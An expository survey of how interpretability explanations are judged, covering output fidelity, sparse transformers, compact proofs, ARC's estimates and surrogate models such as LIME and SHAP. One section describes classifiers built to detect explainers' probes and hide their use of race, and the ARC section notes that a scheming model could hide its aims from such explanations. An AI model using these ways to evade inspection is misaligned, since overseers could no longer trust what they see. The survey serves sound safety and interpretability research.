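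The sceptics argued that we can't tell from a score of 90% alone whether an explanation captures what is distinctive about a strong model, but nobody showed that an explanation with that score must miss it. If the sceptics are right, the remedy is to measure performance on tasks where the strong model does better than weaker ones. The participants discussed a set of programming problems of which GPT-4 solved about 50% and GPT-3.5 about 20%. An explanation of GPT-4 that solved 40% when substituted for the model would have to contain something that GPT-3.5 lacked. The participant who described this test doubted that current methods could pass it, since programming uses so much of the model at once. An easier target was to explain components of GPT-2 medium well enough that, if the same approach were applied to the whole model, the result would perform as well as GPT-2 small.

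The right threshold also depends on the claim. Large gaps between predicted and actual outputs are acceptable when the claim is that a feature contributes to a behaviour, but not when the claim is that nothing else contributes.

### Scores that nobody can yet pass

Leo Gao (2025), who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that such a standard is useful for day-to-day research even if 99% is far out of reach. He wants researchers to aim at understanding networks completely. He admits that nobody has a watertight definition of complete understanding, but thinks the field can measure progress towards it, much as AI developers made rapid progress on benchmarks without an agreed definition of general intelligence.

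Gao proposes two kinds of measurement. The first tests descriptions of features. A researcher writes down when a feature is active, uses that description to simulate its activations, puts the simulated values into the network, and checks whether performance holds up. This closes the gap noted above, because performance then depends on the description itself. The second applies causal scrubbing, or something stricter, to circuits. He says the strongest forms of these metrics give every existing method "a score of precisely zero". Researchers therefore have to use weaker ones for now, and progress means moving to stronger ones as methods improve.

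He sees an incentive problem in this. Explaining the same behaviour under a harder test is valuable, but the resulting paper looks no more impressive than the previous one. He argues that the field should reward rigour more.

Gao is right that a field with unmet standards still has things to improve. But a metric on which every method scores zero cannot rank those methods, so researchers have to get feedback from weaker metrics. How useful that feedback is depends on whether a method that improves on a weak metric also gets closer to passing a strong one. It may not, since Geng and colleagues found cases where the circuit with the better score matched the network less often. Gao expects researchers to find and replace flawed metrics, which is a reasonable reply as long as they keep looking for flaws.

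### The network as its own explanation

A more basic objection is that the network itself, offered as its own explanation, would score perfectly on any test of outputs. An exact copy preserves all the behaviour, including the rare and dangerous parts, but nobody learns anything from it.

The objection applies in practice, because real methods drift towards this useless solution when researchers demand accuracy. In the comments on the 2023 dialogue, one reader suggested that researchers should keep working on whatever their explanation fails to capture until they reach 99%. Another replied that people had tried this and that, with existing methods, a circuit reaches 99% only by including a large fraction of the model. Output fidelity therefore works as a standard for explanations only if they must also be brief. There are several ways to measure brevity, and they don't always agree.

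The simplest way to measure brevity is to count parts. One fixes the accuracy that a circuit must reach, then looks for the smallest circuit that reaches it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao et al., OpenAI) used this measure and changed how the networks were trained so that small circuits would exist. In an ordinary transformer nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to many places. The researchers trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually tightened the limit until only about 1 weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models.

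They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, depending on which opened it. For each task they searched for the smallest set of nodes (single neurons and similarly small units) that gave a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. They froze every other node at its average over the training distribution. The team could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by allowing it more connections, but at any given accuracy, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

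The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough to describe in full:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron becomes active at an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second signal to the end of the string.
3. The copied signal raises the probability of the matching closing mark.

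Gao compares circuits like this with the one that Wang and colleagues found for indirect object identification in 2022. That circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, and the team did not try to explain the MLPs. He says the new circuits explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The new test is also somewhat harder, because it averages over all training data, which removes most information about the task. The earlier team averaged over prompts for the task, which kept the information that a name comes next.

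The comparison favors the new method in some ways. The 2022 team had to explain an existing model, while the OpenAI team built models to be explained. The OpenAI team studied three circuits by hand, which it chose because they seemed simple. After pruning, it also rescaled and shifted each circuit's outputs to correct the circuit's confidence, and said it was unclear whether this was principled. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, so the team doesn't expect them to match the most capable models. In early experiments, it trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned maps between the two. When the team changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became more likely to use the other mark.

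Their best evidence came from a prediction about new inputs. Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over the text so far to estimate how deeply the lists are nested, and compares the average with a threshold. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so a model that works this way should treat a long nested list as flat. The sparse model made this mistake with nothing ablated, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A bare list of the circuit's components would not have suggested the experiment, and a good score on the original task would not have revealed the weakness. Like substitution, this is a test of outputs, but it is more demanding because the researchers had to make their prediction before they saw the result.

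A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models were interpretable one at a time, far more than in the ordinary models used for comparison. Interpreting single weights matters because a small circuit for one task may consist of parts that do other things in other tasks. For example, the OpenAI team's account of the list-closing circuit uses 6 channels, but these have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the team thought it would be hard to trace the circuit without data from the specific task.

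Large models may have no explanation that is both short and accurate, a possibility the OpenAI team itself raises. A critic commenting on Gao's essay argued more strongly that the world is very detailed, AI systems absorb much of that detail, and no person can hold it all in mind. The critic added that looking up only the details relevant to one question would not solve this problem, because a perfect answer would also require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the system invalidates it.

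### From counting parts to counting bits

Counting parts can be misleading, because some parts take much longer to describe than others. Description length, the number of bits needed to write something down, is a more general measure. A good explanation has a small total description length, which is its own length plus the length of the corrections needed to turn its predictions into the network's real outputs. The total is large for a copy of the network, which needs no corrections but is itself enormous, and also for the short statement "it predicts text", because the corrections would have to supply nearly all the information about the outputs.

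A commenter on the 2023 dialogue imagined a network that draws animals to show how this can differ from sparsity. The network's early layers turn a request into fifty numbers for traits such as furriness, size and tail length, and its later layers draw the animal those numbers describe. An SAE trained on a large set of requests might find one feature for giraffes, another for elephants and so on. Only one feature would be active on any request, so the explanation would look very sparse.

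Suppose there are 1,000 animals. Naming one takes about 10 bits, far fewer than listing its fifty numbers. But the dictionary has to store the fifty numbers for every animal, 50,000 in all, and it has no entry for a unicorn, which the later layers could draw if someone set the fifty numbers by hand. Sparsity measures only the number of entries in use, not the size of the dictionary. An explanation in terms of the fifty numbers is shorter overall and closer to how the network draws.

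Another commenter defended SAEs by arguing that language models are different. They do a huge number of things but only a few at a time, so no short list of variables would cover them all, and a dictionary of limited size has no room for a thousand entries per task. Both arguments seem sound, so sparsity seems to be a good proxy for brevity when a network's tasks rarely overlap, but a poor one within a single task whose variables combine freely.

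### Explanations as short proofs

A stricter approach combines accuracy and brevity in a mathematical proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, took this approach with a very small transformer, with one attention head and no MLP, whose task was to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 versions from different random starting points, and the versions averaged 99.92% accuracy. For each one, they tried to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible lists.

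One can always do this by running the network on all 64⁴ lists, or about 17 million. The result is exact and requires no understanding of the network. The triviality objection applies to this proof, but it is now easy to answer because the proof is extremely long. To find a shorter one, Gross and colleagues had to know how the network works. They found that its attention head attends far more to larger numbers (each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it) and copies whatever it attends to, and that the order of the list hardly matters.

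That knowledge lets a proof skip most of the cases. Gross and colleagues proved, for example, that a network of this design must be correct on the list 5, 20, 9, 12 if it is correct on every simpler list made from the largest number, the last number and at most one of the others. They then had to check only these simpler lists. They reduced the work further by treating small numbers as a group and replacing the full table of attention scores with a simple rule based on size.

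| Proof | What it relies on | Approximate operations | Accuracy proved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | Nothing about the network's workings | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Simpler lists only | The separate paths through the network, and the unimportance of order | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Full explanation | Also the way attention grows with size | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Full explanation, without one refinement | The same, but ignoring that some quantities barely vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

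The middle two rows show the trade-off between proof length and proved accuracy. Using a little understanding of the network makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the proved accuracy by fewer than five percentage points. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers it by another 25 points, because the simple rule for attention is only approximately true. In the last two rows, the proofs are the same length, but using one more fact about the network doubles the proved accuracy. Gross and colleagues found a similar pattern across their 151 networks. The more closely a network's attention scores followed the simple rule, the higher the accuracy they could establish with a proof of the same length.

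Proofs treat unexplained parts in the opposite way from optimal ablation, by assuming that those parts do as much harm as possible. This makes it much harder for a flawed explanation to pass. Each step of a proof must also be true of the code, so a false account of the mechanism can't support a proof even if it gets the outputs right. For example, an account of bubble sort passes every substitution test on a program that runs selection sort, but nobody can use it to prove anything about that program.

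*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) compares ways to judge interpretability research by standards from the philosophy of science. It treats compact proofs as a way to score an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, whatever method produced the explanation.

Assuming the worst can make a proof useless, though. The attention scores in these networks come from multiplying four matrices. Approximating the final product gives a small error, but approximating each matrix separately and assuming that the four errors combine in the worst way gives an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guarantees nothing. In practice the errors mostly cancel, but Gross and colleagues knew of no short reason why, and suspected that often there isn't one. If they are right, the problem will get worse with every layer, and a nearly correct explanation could still give no useful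 guarantee about a large network.

### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, has since pursued a less strict version of the idea that replaces proofs with estimates. An estimate may assume that errors are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a reason to think otherwise. But it must still be derived from the structure of the network, not from running the network on some inputs and assuming that the rest are similar. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference with a network that outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs, where a crude analysis had suggested an average of 0. Sampling would put the average at about 1. ARC's method would add only those hundred cases to its total until it had an explanation that covered the others.

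Sampling then provides the standard to beat. Suppose that running the network on N random inputs is affordable. According to what ARC calls the matching sampling principle, some estimator should be able to use a suitable explanation, in the same amount of time, to achieve

(estimate − true average)² ≤ variance of the outputs / N

which is the error one would expect from the N samples. The explanation may be about as long as the network's own list of weights, but not much longer. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton presented the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

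The triviality objection arose again in a new form, because an explanation could simply state the network's average output for the estimator to read off. ARC's solution was to require good estimates for a whole family of questions, with the particular question drawn at random. A short explanation can't list all the answers, so it has to contain information from which the estimator can work them out. The same precaution would improve many ordinary tests of output fidelity, which use a single fixed task.

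ARC also uses a form of description length called surprise accounting, which Hilton set out in a June 2024 post. The method adds bits for every check that could have turned out differently, and for any remaining gap between the estimate and the truth. ARC counts the network as fully understood if the total is no larger than the amount of selection that training applied to it, because training then accounts for every coincidence in the explanation.

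ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks released in January 2026, includes a worked example of explaining a 10-parameter network that identifies the smaller of two numbers and errs about once in 13,000 tries. The explanation uses 14 bits to check the signs of the 10 parameters and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1 in size. It uses 4 more bits to compare pairs of coefficients in four regions of the input space, and 11 bits for each of two further regions, where a pair of coefficients has to agree to within 1 part in 2,048. The total of 40 bits is plausibly about as much selection as training applied. The explanation also gives the error rate almost exactly after a handful of calculations, whereas sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

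The next larger networks were much harder to understand. ARC believes that it more or less understands a network with 32 parameters. Despite substantial effort, it does not understand one with 432 parameters, which finds the second largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers worked out that 5 of its 16 internal neurons track quantities such as the largest number so far, or the largest excluding a particular entry. Using the same idea, they built a network by hand that is 99% accurate.

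The handmade network is readable, and it must give the same answer as the trained one on at least 94% of lists, since both are right that often. ARC still does not count it as an explanation of how the trained network works. The researchers could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those of the handmade one, and could not use what they had learned to estimate the trained network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does.

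Progress since then has been mostly on networks with random weights. A later overview by a researcher at ARC describes an estimator for multilayer perceptrons that beats sampling on average over such networks. Trained networks are harder because training puts structure into the weights, and the estimator needs information about that structure. ARC hopes to record it as training creates it. The researcher writes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag."

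ARC has also given up on making explanations that people can understand, which most interpretability researchers want. Its explanations are for algorithms to use, and it accepts that they may be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. Brevity in this sense rules out trivial answers but doesn't make the explanations readable. It may even work against safety. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* points out that an explanation of limited length can't include everything, and that scheming, in which a model hides its real aims, may contribute nothing to the model's measured performance. An explanation selected for accounting for performance in few bits could then leave scheming out. Someone who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the group now had much clearer answers to most of the questions raised there, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

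## Surrogate models and the fidelity debate in explainable AI

ARC's handmade network usually agrees with the trained one, but ARC doesn't count the handmade network as an explanation. Researchers in explainable AI, an older field that mostly studies systems for classifying people, documents and images, have often treated such agreement as success. They train a simple model, called a surrogate model, to imitate a complex one, and offer the surrogate as the explanation. They treat the complex model as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. A surrogate's fidelity is how closely its outputs agree with those of the black box.

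In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik used decision trees to imitate neural networks in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of simple questions. The network could label as many invented examples as they wanted, so they had plenty of data for choosing each question. They limited each tree to 15 questions and defined fidelity as the percentage of test cases that the tree and the network put in the same class. Fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9% across four tasks. The trees were also more accurate than trees trained directly on the data. In diagnosing heart disease, the imitation tree was right 81.8% of the time, compared with 71.0% for a standard tree and 84.5% for the network.

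Fidelity and accuracy already differed in these results. On a task about DNA sequences, the tree was right in 87.6% of cases but agreed with the network in only 85.7%.

### Explaining one prediction at a time

A tree that is small enough to read usually can't imitate a large model everywhere. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, therefore tried to imitate the black box only near the input they wanted to explain. Their method, LIME, makes many altered copies of a text by deleting random words, runs the black box on each copy, and fits a small linear model to the results. Formally, the explanation of the prediction for an input x is

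ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

The terms are as follows:

- f is the black box, and f(x) is the probability it gives to the class in question.
- G is a family of simple models, and g is one of them. In a linear model, each word that is present adds or subtracts a fixed amount.
- π_x(z) is the weight given to an altered copy z. It equals exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is the distance between x and z, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
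- L measures how badly g imitates f near x. It is the sum over all copies of π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², where z′ records which words z still contains.
- Ω(g) is the complexity of g. Ribeiro and colleagues made it infinite for any model that used more than K words, which sets a hard limit on length.

The objective balances accuracy against brevity, as description length does, but it measures accuracy only near x. SHAP, a related method from 2017, also fits a local linear model but takes its weights from game theory, so the features' contributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one.

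LIME helped people find faults in classifiers. One classifier was 94% accurate at telling posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which had nothing to do with either subject. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. In another test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

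"'Why Should I Trust You?': Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier" also tested LIME on classifiers that used at most ten features for any input, and LIME recovered more than 90% of the features that mattered. This is better evidence than a fidelity score because it compares the explanation with the features the classifier uses, but the test requires a classifier that people can already interpret.

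### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that surrogate explanations "must be wrong". A surrogate that was completely faithful to what the black box computes would equal the black box, and nobody would need the black box any more. Any other surrogate is wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the black box 90% of the time gives a wrong account in the other 10%, and Rudin concludes that one can trust neither the surrogate nor the black box.

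This argument is a little hasty. Anyone who can run both models on a case can see whether they agree on it, so the wrong 10% isn't hidden. Checking whether they agree for the same reason is much harder. Even a surrogate that matched every output could compute those outputs differently, as the two sorting programs show. Rudin's second objection, which she considers more important, is that a surrogate can match a black box almost perfectly while using completely different features.

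Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of the same dependence. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data. A linear model might give weight to race only because it can't represent the nonlinear effect of age. Rudin proposes that researchers call such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

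Cynthia Rudin would rather replace black boxes with models that people can read. A list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. Where such a model exists, it is hard to see why a court should use anything else. But a readable design doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) points out that researchers have often had to withdraw claims that a model's design made its explanations faithful. For example, many had read attention weights as a record of what a model relied on.

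### False models that help people understand

Philosophers have defended surrogates by comparing them with scientific models. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts that a surrogate computes a different function from the black box and sometimes gives different outputs, but denies that it therefore provides little understanding. The ideal gas law treats molecules as perfectly elastic spheres that take up almost no space and don't attract one another. No such molecules exist, but students who learn the law understand gases better. According to Fleisher, LIME's linear models simplify in a similar way. He says they are easy to follow, show which features make no difference, and direct attention to the causal pattern of interest. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, likewise argues that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth, and tries to separate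 useful idealization from deception.

The comparison with the gas law shows that a false model can still explain something, but it gives less support to any particular surrogate. Physicists know fairly well when the gas law fails, whereas someone who reads a LIME explanation usually doesn't know where the linear model stops working. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) makes this defence conditional on users knowing where the explanation departs from the model. The gas law is also a poor guide to what individual molecules do. Similarly, a surrogate may well be wrong about a detail that someone wants to know, such as whether a classifier uses race.

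Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, instead defend these explanations as useful. They argue that doctors' explanations often don't match how they reached a judgement either, and people still rely on them. In one study they cite, radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when the system also highlighted the regions that influenced it. They also cite studies in which explanations made people rely too much on the AI or lowered the team's performance, so the benefit depends on the setting. Where explanations do help, the benefit justifies showing doctors the highlighted regions, but it doesn't show that those regions correctly describe how the system works.

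### Explanations built to mislead

Two experiments from 2019 tested how badly surrogates can go wrong when someone wants them to. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited the fact that both methods run the black box on altered inputs, which look quite different from real ones. They built a classifier in two parts:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise

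Here the output of f depends only on race or gender, while ψ uses only harmless features. A third model, trained to tell real inputs from altered ones, determines which of the two is used.

One of their datasets covered 6,172 defendants in Florida, and f used race to label them. When ψ used a single meaningless feature the team had added to the data, LIME ranked that feature first for every defendant in the test set. On real defendants, the combined classifier still made exactly the same decisions as f. SHAP was harder to fool. The attack removed race from first place for 84% of defendants, and for 67% when ψ used two meaningless features. The classifier built to fool SHAP also agreed with f on only 91% of real defendants.

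Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, kept the classifier fixed and manipulated the explanation. They asked 47 law students which features a model for bail decisions should and should not use. The students most often ruled out race and gender and wanted previous jail terms and previous failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then used records of about 32,000 defendants to train a classifier made of if-then rules, which used race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted. They also produced three high-fidelity explanations of the classifier, each another set of if-then rules. In the main test, 41 of the students each saw either the classifier itself or one explanation, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

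| What the students saw | Fidelity | Share who trusted the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The classifier itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender and both wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation with both wanted features, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

The three explanations were within 1.6 percentage points of one another in fidelity, but trust ranged from 10% to 88%. The groups had only about ten students each, but the differences in trust are too large for that to matter much. Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned the students that the explanations showed only correlations. In a follow-up, six other students could ask for different explanations of the same classifier, including explanations of how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it.

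An explanation can have perfect fidelity and still conceal that a model uses a feature it should not use. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with two features, x₁ and x₂, that always have the same value. The black box outputs 1 when x₂ is at least 0, and the explanation outputs 1 when x₁ is at least 0. They would disagree if x₁ were 1 and x₂ were −1, but the data contain no such case, so fidelity is 100%. If x₂ is a feature the model should not use, the explanation conceals its use.

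The two experiments exploit opposite weaknesses. In realistic cases, race is correlated with other features, so an explanation can omit it and lose very little fidelity. Distinguishing the effect of race from theirs requires unusual cases in which the correlation doesn't hold. LIME and SHAP create unusual cases, but a classifier can detect these and behave differently on them. Measuring fidelity more precisely doesn't solve the problem with either kind of case.

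Surrogates may mislead even when nobody intends to deceive. ProPublica's, for example, may have erred in the other direction by including race where the black box did not use it. Where there is a motive to deceive, *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) recommends testing a system's decisions directly instead of its explanations. This would have exposed Slack and colleagues' classifier for the Florida data immediately, since it gave one label to African-American defendants and the other to everyone else.

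### Matching the network and matching the world

People also use surrogates to learn why a network predicts well, and sometimes to learn about the thing it predicts. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested the first use by training networks to predict a number and fitting a linear surrogate g to each network f. The fidelity score is the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces:

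λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

For a network that predicted medical insurance costs, the surrogate scored 0.92 against the network's outputs. Measured against the real costs on the same kind of scale, the network scored 0.87, a linear model trained directly on the costs scored 0.78, and the surrogate scored 0.67.

Unsurprisingly, the surrogate did worse than the other linear model. Ordinary linear regression finds the linear model that best fits the costs, so a linear model fitted to anything else can't do better on the same data. But the size of the gap, 0.11, is odd. If both models were exact fits to the data used for scoring, the gap would have to come from errors in the network that a linear correction could remove, and removing them would raise the network's score from 0.87 to 0.98. Such an easy improvement seems unlikely, so some of the gap probably comes from how Eshbaugh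 fitted and tested the models.

The result still shows that a linear surrogate with a fidelity of 0.92 can leave out what makes the network better than a linear model. That advantage must come from the nonlinear part of what the network learned, which no linear surrogate can represent.

Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, using only data from the middle 80% of the income range. Fidelity was about 0.65 both in that range and among the richest 10%. The surrogate predicted prices much worse than the network in the middle range, but better than the network among the richest. The network had therefore become unreliable among the richest without any change in fidelity. Fidelity isn't meant to detect this, since a good explanation of a network should reproduce the network's mistakes.

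Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, consider scientists who explain a network to learn about nature. They argue that even if the explanation is right about what the network relies on and the network predicts well, the scientist can't conclude that nature works the same way. These assumptions are much stronger than high fidelity. In one of their cases, networks detected a viral infection from chest X-rays partly by using the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. The explanations correctly showed this. The markers predicted infection only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

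Testing at more hospitals would not always reveal such a problem. If sick patients were positioned differently from healthy ones everywhere, a network could detect the position instead of the disease and pass every test. Even a network that was right about every possible patient could reach its answers by steps unlike anything in the body. Oh and Jin conclude that explanations of networks can suggest hypotheses about nature, which scientists must then support with other evidence.

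### What changes with access to the inside

Oh and Jin explicitly apply their conclusion to circuits. A circuit gives more detail than a list of important inputs, but that detail is only about the network. This matters little to a safety researcher who only wants to know what the network does, but it matters a great deal to a biologist.

Correlated features also cause problems for explanations of a network's internals. If two signals inside a network nearly always rise and fall together, an explanation can name the wrong one and still score well on ordinary text, which rarely separates them. Ablation can be used to try to separate them, but it can produce unnatural activations, much as LIME produces unnatural inputs.

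Rudin's first argument carries over less well, because researchers can explain one part of a network at a time, and a perfect explanation of that part would not make the whole network redundant. Her remedy is also harder to apply. Three rules can replace COMPAS, but nobody has a model as readable as those rules that can hold a conversation or write software. The weight-sparse transformers that come closest take a great deal of compute to train.

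The most important difference is that researchers who can see inside a network can study more than its inputs and outputs. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's example, such researchers could trace the connection from x₂ to the output, or change the signal it carries and see whether the output changes, without needing a case in which x₁ and x₂ differ. But this access helps only if the test uses it. Transcoders are surrogates for single layers. A researcher who scores them only by the network's final outputs is no better protected against a wrong mechanism than Craven and Shavlik were with their trees.

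## The same outputs from a different mechanism

The main objection to output fidelity is that even a perfect score doesn't show that an explanation describes the right mechanism. An explanation of a behaviour has to describe what produces that behaviour, but the score depends only on the outputs, and several mechanisms can produce the same outputs, as the two sorting programs do.

Someone who knew only a barometer's readings could forecast the weather quite well without learning what causes it. The reading falls before a storm because the air pressure falls, and holding the needle still would not prevent the storm.

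Unlike a barometer reading, most explanations of networks describe steps that would lead to the output. Philosophers of science distinguish explaining how something could work from explaining how it does work. Someone who sees only the face of a clock might describe gears driven by a falling weight. Those gears would move the hands correctly, but the clock may contain a battery and a quartz crystal. Similarly, a replacement model that reproduces a network's outputs shows that its own mechanism could produce them, but the network may use a different one.

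This objection is logically hard to dispute, but its practical importance depends on how often wrong mechanisms score well. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) points out that replacing a network one layer at a time constrains the possible mechanisms much more tightly. Two sorting programs that had to hold the same numbers in memory after every step would probably be the same program. Transcoders for single layers are under a similar constraint, since each has to reproduce the output of its own MLP, so a wrong mechanism would have to fit within a single layer's computation.

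### Is there one right mechanism?

The objection assumes that there is a fact about which mechanism a network uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this assumption because what they call explanatory faithfulness, unlike behavioural faithfulness, requires an explanation's steps to match something in the network. They call what the steps must match the ur-explanation, an idealised account of the network's behaviour on some set of inputs in terms of the structures it has learned.

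Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt an argument that philosophers use to defend belief in electrons. If physics were badly wrong about what exists, its long run of accurate new predictions would be a miracle, so physics is probably about right. By the same reasoning, they argue that networks' internal representations probably correspond to real features of the world, because networks predict well on data they weren't trained on. They then argue that if a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and causal tests confirm that those activations represent what they seem to, it would be a miracle if the explanation were far from the ur-explanation. They also conclude that each network has only one ur-explanation.

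The no-miracles argument gives some support to the claim that successful explanations are roughly right, but hardly any to the claim that only one is. The absolute value |x|, which removes a number's minus sign, equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest alone. It also equals 2 · ReLU(x) − x. Both formulas predict every output exactly, so we can't tell from the outputs alone which one a network uses.

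A network's weights might settle which formula it computes, but not how much detail an explanation should include. Ayonrinde and Jaburi endorse a saying that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". If each scale has its own best explanation, a network has several best explanations. These may all summarise the same underlying computation, but the only complete account of that computation is the full record of the arithmetic, which explains almost nothing.

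The objection to output fidelity holds even if a network has more than one correct explanation. Several accounts can be right at different levels of detail while others are wrong. If the weights compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), explaining them as computing 2 · ReLU(x) − x is wrong, even though the outputs are the same. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument starts from accurate predictions at every layer and from causal tests, so it gives no reason to trust an explanation that only matches the outputs.

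### A feature that the network doesn't have

Olah used a toy model that computes absolute values to show that an explanation's mechanism can be wrong even within a single step. The model's input is a list of numbers, most of them 0 and the rest random numbers between −1 and 1. The layer computes the absolute value of each number as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Olah trained transcoders to reproduce this layer, with a penalty for using many features at once, and they recovered almost exactly the right features.

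He then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), recur throughout the training data. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder acquired an extra feature, which contributes

p · ReLU(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

to the output. Training sets the scale λ and the threshold b. Suppose that λ is 1 and b is 2. On p, the three numbers add up to 3, so the ReLU gives 1 and the feature writes a 1 in each of the first three positions, which is correct. On most other inputs, the sum is below 2 and the feature is off.

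The original layer has nothing like this feature and treats p like any other input. The transcoder memorised p because the penalty favours fewer active features, and memorising p takes one where the layer's own method takes three. The ordinary features for those three positions shifted so that they stayed off when p appeared. Olah found that the amount of memorisation depended on the product of p's frequency and the penalty's strength.

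The transcoder gives the right output on p by the wrong mechanism, as a small change to the input shows. If the first input drops from 1 to 0.9, the layer's output changes from (1, 1, 1) to (0.9, 1, 1). The memorising feature on its own would give (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), as if the second and third outputs depended on the first input.

Text used to train language models also contains many repeated passages, such as software licences. A network may well have memorised some of them, and a transcoder should then have features for those. But a transcoder could also memorise a licence that the network handles by general rules, and a good score on that licence wouldn't show whether the network had memorised it too.

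Olah thinks he underestimated this risk when researchers moved from SAEs to transcoders in 2024. An SAE only describes what the activations contain, so an odd choice of features may be inconvenient without being false. A transcoder's features amount to a claim about how the layer computes its output, and that claim can be false.

### Matching the response to small changes

Olah's proposed remedy is to train transcoders to match the layer's Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three positions of p, the layer's Jacobian is on the left and the memorising feature's is on the right:

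| Output | Layer: x₁ | Layer: x₂ | Layer: x₃ | Feature: x₁ | Feature: x₂ | Feature: x₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| y₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The extra training penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables, ‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖². Computing full tables for a large model would take a huge amount of computation, so Olah compares the effects of a nudge in a random direction v on the MLP and the transcoder. This gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant. In the toy model, training with this penalty removed the memorising feature, but the features for the first three positions were still slightly off.

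Olah presented all this as preliminary and described two problems with it. A transcoder can satisfy the penalty with features that have large weights but are barely active, which affect the Jacobian a lot but add little to the sparsity loss. Matching the Jacobian perfectly may also be the wrong target. Networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons that also represent other features. The Jacobian then includes faint traces of those other features, which a good explanation should leave out.

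A more basic limit is that a layer's Jacobian depends only on its outputs on neighbouring inputs. Two formulas that agree everywhere, such as the two for |x|, therefore also have the same Jacobian everywhere. Matching Jacobians is still a test of outputs, though a stricter one, and it can detect a wrong mechanism only if that mechanism gives a different output on some nearby input.

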